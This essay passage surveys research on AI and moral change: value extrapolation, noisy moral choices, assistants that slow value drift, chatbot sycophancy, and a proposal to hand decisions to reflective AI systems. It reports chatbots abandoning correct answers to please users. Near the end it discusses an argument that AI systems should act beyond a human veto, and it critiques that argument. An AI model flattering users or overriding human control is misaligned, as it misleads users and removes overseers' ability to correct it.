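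Extrapolation helped very little. When Qiu and colleagues trained directly on the preferences, without RLHF's second model, following the present scored 31.7 on the prediction task, while extrapolating along a straight line scored 31.3 and along a curve 30.1. The curve did best on the co-evolution task, but following the present with RLHF came close, at 38.6. Some runs damaged the system so badly that it could no longer answer questions properly. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

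If values changed as a random walk does, no method could reliably beat following current values, because the best forecast of a random walk is its present position. The results therefore give no sign of a trend that a system could learn from the past. But they are only weak evidence against one, because the historical models are poor substitutes for historical people. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text. Asked how God and the King are related, the thirteenth-century model began one sentence with "In many monarchies", as a modern encyclopedia might. The model that Yakura and colleagues used in their experiment on moral decline avoids this problem because it was trained only on text from before 1930.

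The scoring measures progress by closeness to later centuries, a problem that better models would not fix. It assumes that later values are better, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because it assumes no particular direction of progress. If someone had run the same test in 1700, using the two previous centuries, an AI system that led people to accept slavery would have earned a high score, because Europeans had built the Atlantic slave system in that time.

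Extrapolation also ignores why people changed their minds. A trend fitted to two centuries of preferences is the same whether people responded to the testimony of former slaves or copied a fashionable elite. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that extending old trends also can't produce new moral concepts, which they think drove much of past progress. They suggest that AI systems might also help with moral philosophy directly.

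### Telling a change of mind from noise

People's moral choices also change within days, and a system that learns from those choices has to decide which changes to follow. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed so that participants would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

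On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

Nobody has to change their mind to produce such figures. Suppose a woman leans towards patient A in a hard case, and always has an 80 per cent chance of choosing A. She departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, and any two of her answers will differ with probability

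*2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32*,

although her view stays the same throughout. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was more than random noise, because it was greater in cases that participants found difficult and among people who weighed more features. But noise would also matter most in difficult cases, where a brief lapse of attention can tip the balance.

The comparison between sessions is better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but noise alone would not make agreement decline as the gap between sessions grew.

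Participants also changed in different ways. The 147 steadiest came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired. Another 153 gave unsteady answers and kept changing how much weight they put on each feature. An AI model trained on each person's own choices was wrong 16 percentage points more often for this unsteady group than for the steadiest one. Its errors for the unsteady group also tended to grow with time since training.

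Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should align with a person's earlier preference, the later one, some average of the two, or neither. They answer that it depends on why the preference changed, and because choices alone can't show this, they recommend also collecting people's reasons. Jonathan Haidt's experiments suggest treating those reasons with some caution, since people often give reasons that had little to do with their judgement.

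Testing whether a participant's change of mind depends on a reason would be more reliable than asking her. Suppose she stops holding a patient's drinking against him after reading that alcoholism is partly inherited. If she returns to her old view on hearing that the report was wrong, her change of mind depended on that reason. If she returns to it after resting, tiredness probably caused the change. The study lasted about two weeks and used invented patients, so it can't show how often people change their moral views for good reasons over a lifetime.

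### Assistants that hold people to their old values

If personal AI assistants learn their users' values and then influence them, they might slow down moral change. Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has such an assistant. In its simplest form the model is

*V′ = α(M − V) + w(E − V)*

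*M′ = λ(V − M)*.

Here *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's record of them, and *E* for the values that would serve the user best in current circumstances. A dash marks the rate of change. The assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength *α*, the user learns from circumstances at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its record at rate *λ*. The full simulations also include random exploration and the influence of neighbours.

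If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, users end up trailing behind them by a distance of

*(v/w)(1 + α/λ)*.

The table below shows the effects of stronger influence with the paper's standard settings (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.1). The last column covers a variant in which institutions also adapt to what people value, at a rate of 0.05.

| Influence of the assistant (*α*) | Distance users trail behind | Speed of social change, as a share of the outside pressure for it |
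|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 14% |

Tomašev and colleagues call the slowdown in the last column "double stagnation", because assistants hold back people and people hold back institutions. Users are unlikely to notice it, because the assistant's record of their values trails their actual values by only *v/λ*, or 0.02, however strongly it influences them. In the model, people give up an assistant only if it misjudges what they value, so with a gap this small the chance that they use it is still 99.8 per cent.

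Values come closest to freezing when the assistant has strong influence and updates slowly; an assistant that updates quickly does much less harm. In the simulations, recovery times after a sudden change in circumstances rose sharply once *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* below 0.1. If the assistant never updated its record, users with *α* at 0.1 would change only a third as fast as their circumstances and keep falling further behind.

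Part of this result follows directly from the assumption that the assistant can only pull people towards their past values, so more influence is bound to slow them down. Real AI systems can also move people away from what they already believe. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, for at least two months.

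The remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose is an assistant that weakens its influence, and updates faster, when a user's values no longer suit the circumstances. The assistant would have to know which values do suit them, and people disagree about that. Values that suit the circumstances may also be bad. In eighteenth-century Jamaica, accepting slavery would have served a young English overseer's career. An assistant that kept reminding him of the scruples he had brought from home would have made him less well adapted but probably a better man. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims about which values people should hold, so their model shows how assistants might slow change, but not when that would be bad.

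### Relevant reasons and irrelevant pressure

A language model can change its answer to a moral question within a single conversation, so it is fairly easy to test whether it responds to reasons. Researchers could describe a dilemma, add a fact that matters, such as that the patient will die without the treatment, and see whether the answer changes. They could then withdraw the fact and see whether the answer changes back. A model that always sticks to its first answer would fail this trial. To identify models that always give way, a second trial would change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or how annoyed the user sounds.

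Language models have often failed tests of the second kind. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could reverse the advice. The human participants did not share this bias, which seemed to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Qiu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by asking each question in several forms and averaging the answers.

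Chatbots also tend towards *sycophancy*, telling users what they seem to want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that chatbots often gave up correct factual answers when a user merely expressed doubt. Developers have since tried to reduce sycophancy, but RLHF may still encourage it, because people tend to choose answers that agree with them. A sycophantic system might drop a prejudice when one user argues well against it, then express it again to the next user who shares it.

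Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that language models have values of their own to revise. In his view, values began with organisms that must keep themselves alive, such as an animal that spits out a bitter, poisonous berry. A language model has no such need. It takes its goals from its users and absorbs human values from what people have written. Heylighen thinks the main task is to make it apply those values intelligently. This account fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than an agent that developers have trained to pursue a goal through thousands of steps.

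If Heylighen is right, language models also lack one way people have corrected moral errors. Enslaved people knew that slavery was bad for them because they suffered from it. A language model can learn about such harm only from others, so it depends on people being free to complain and on developers including their complaints in its training. It would learn consistency reasoning more easily, since human writing contains many examples of people noticing that they have judged similar cases differently.

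### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

The hand-off proposal by Bentham's Bulldog, which the research organisation Forethought published as a guest post in June 2026, relies on AI systems reflecting much better than they do now. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they could come to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim for compassion and honesty when they design a system, whereas evolution was not directed at either. New technologies might also arrive so quickly that no government could make the necessary difficult decisions in time.

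Bentham's Bulldog wants these systems to keep revising their values after the hand-off, because nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably has too. One possible mistake is neglecting the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered. Having AI systems only advise humans might not be enough to correct such mistakes, since many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over wiser machines to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But a beginner can see that Carlsen wins his games, and ethics has no comparable way to see who is right.

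The main objection is that the result of reflection, like that of consistency reasoning, depends on where it starts. Consider three claims:

1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit.
2. Factory farming causes great suffering for a small benefit.
3. Factory farming is not wrong.

The three claims can't all be true. A system that is surest of the first two will give up the third, while one that is surest of the last two will give up the first, perhaps by limiting it to human suffering. Both systems end up consistent without making a logical mistake. Joe Carlsmith's worry about how an AI might extend our moral practices also arises because there is more than one consistent way to revise them.

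The proposal's example shows how much could depend on this. According to *totalism*, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. According to *critical-level* theories, adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare is above a certain level. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the best world under a critical-level theory might have about 1 per cent of the value a totalist could hope for, while the totalist's best world might be bad overall by the critical-level standard. If two careful systems could disagree about which theory is right, handing the future to either would be risky.

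Bentham's Bulldog agrees that handing power to an AI after just any process of reflection could be disastrous, so the proposal requires the AI to have an aptitude for philosophy. Professional philosophers could judge whether a system is better at philosophy than the best humans. People could then ask the system whether there are objective moral truths, and it would fall back on a compromise among human views only if it found none. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, sets similar priorities. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow a true universal ethics if one exists, and otherwise a consensus that could grow out of humanity's moral traditions.

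Philosophers can judge whether an argument is clear and valid more easily than whether its premises are true. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to hold some moral views that no human holds. When a system produces such a view, philosophers will have to decide whether it is an insight or the result of false premises, and their only evidence may be their own moral judgements.

Governments could require the leading companies' AI systems to agree on a plan before it goes ahead. This would give some protection against a company that builds its own interests into its AI, but much less against a mistake the systems share, because developers train them on much the same text and in similar ways.

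Bentham's Bulldog also argues that strange values are not a particular drawback of a hand-off, because human values will eventually drift far from ours anyway unless someone locks them in, which would be worse. But slow drift gives each generation time to object and to undo some of the last one's changes. The proposal partly allows for this by recommending a legal procedure for people to take back control if the hand-off happens early. The procedure would work only if the AI systems obeyed it even after concluding that the people using it were wrong.
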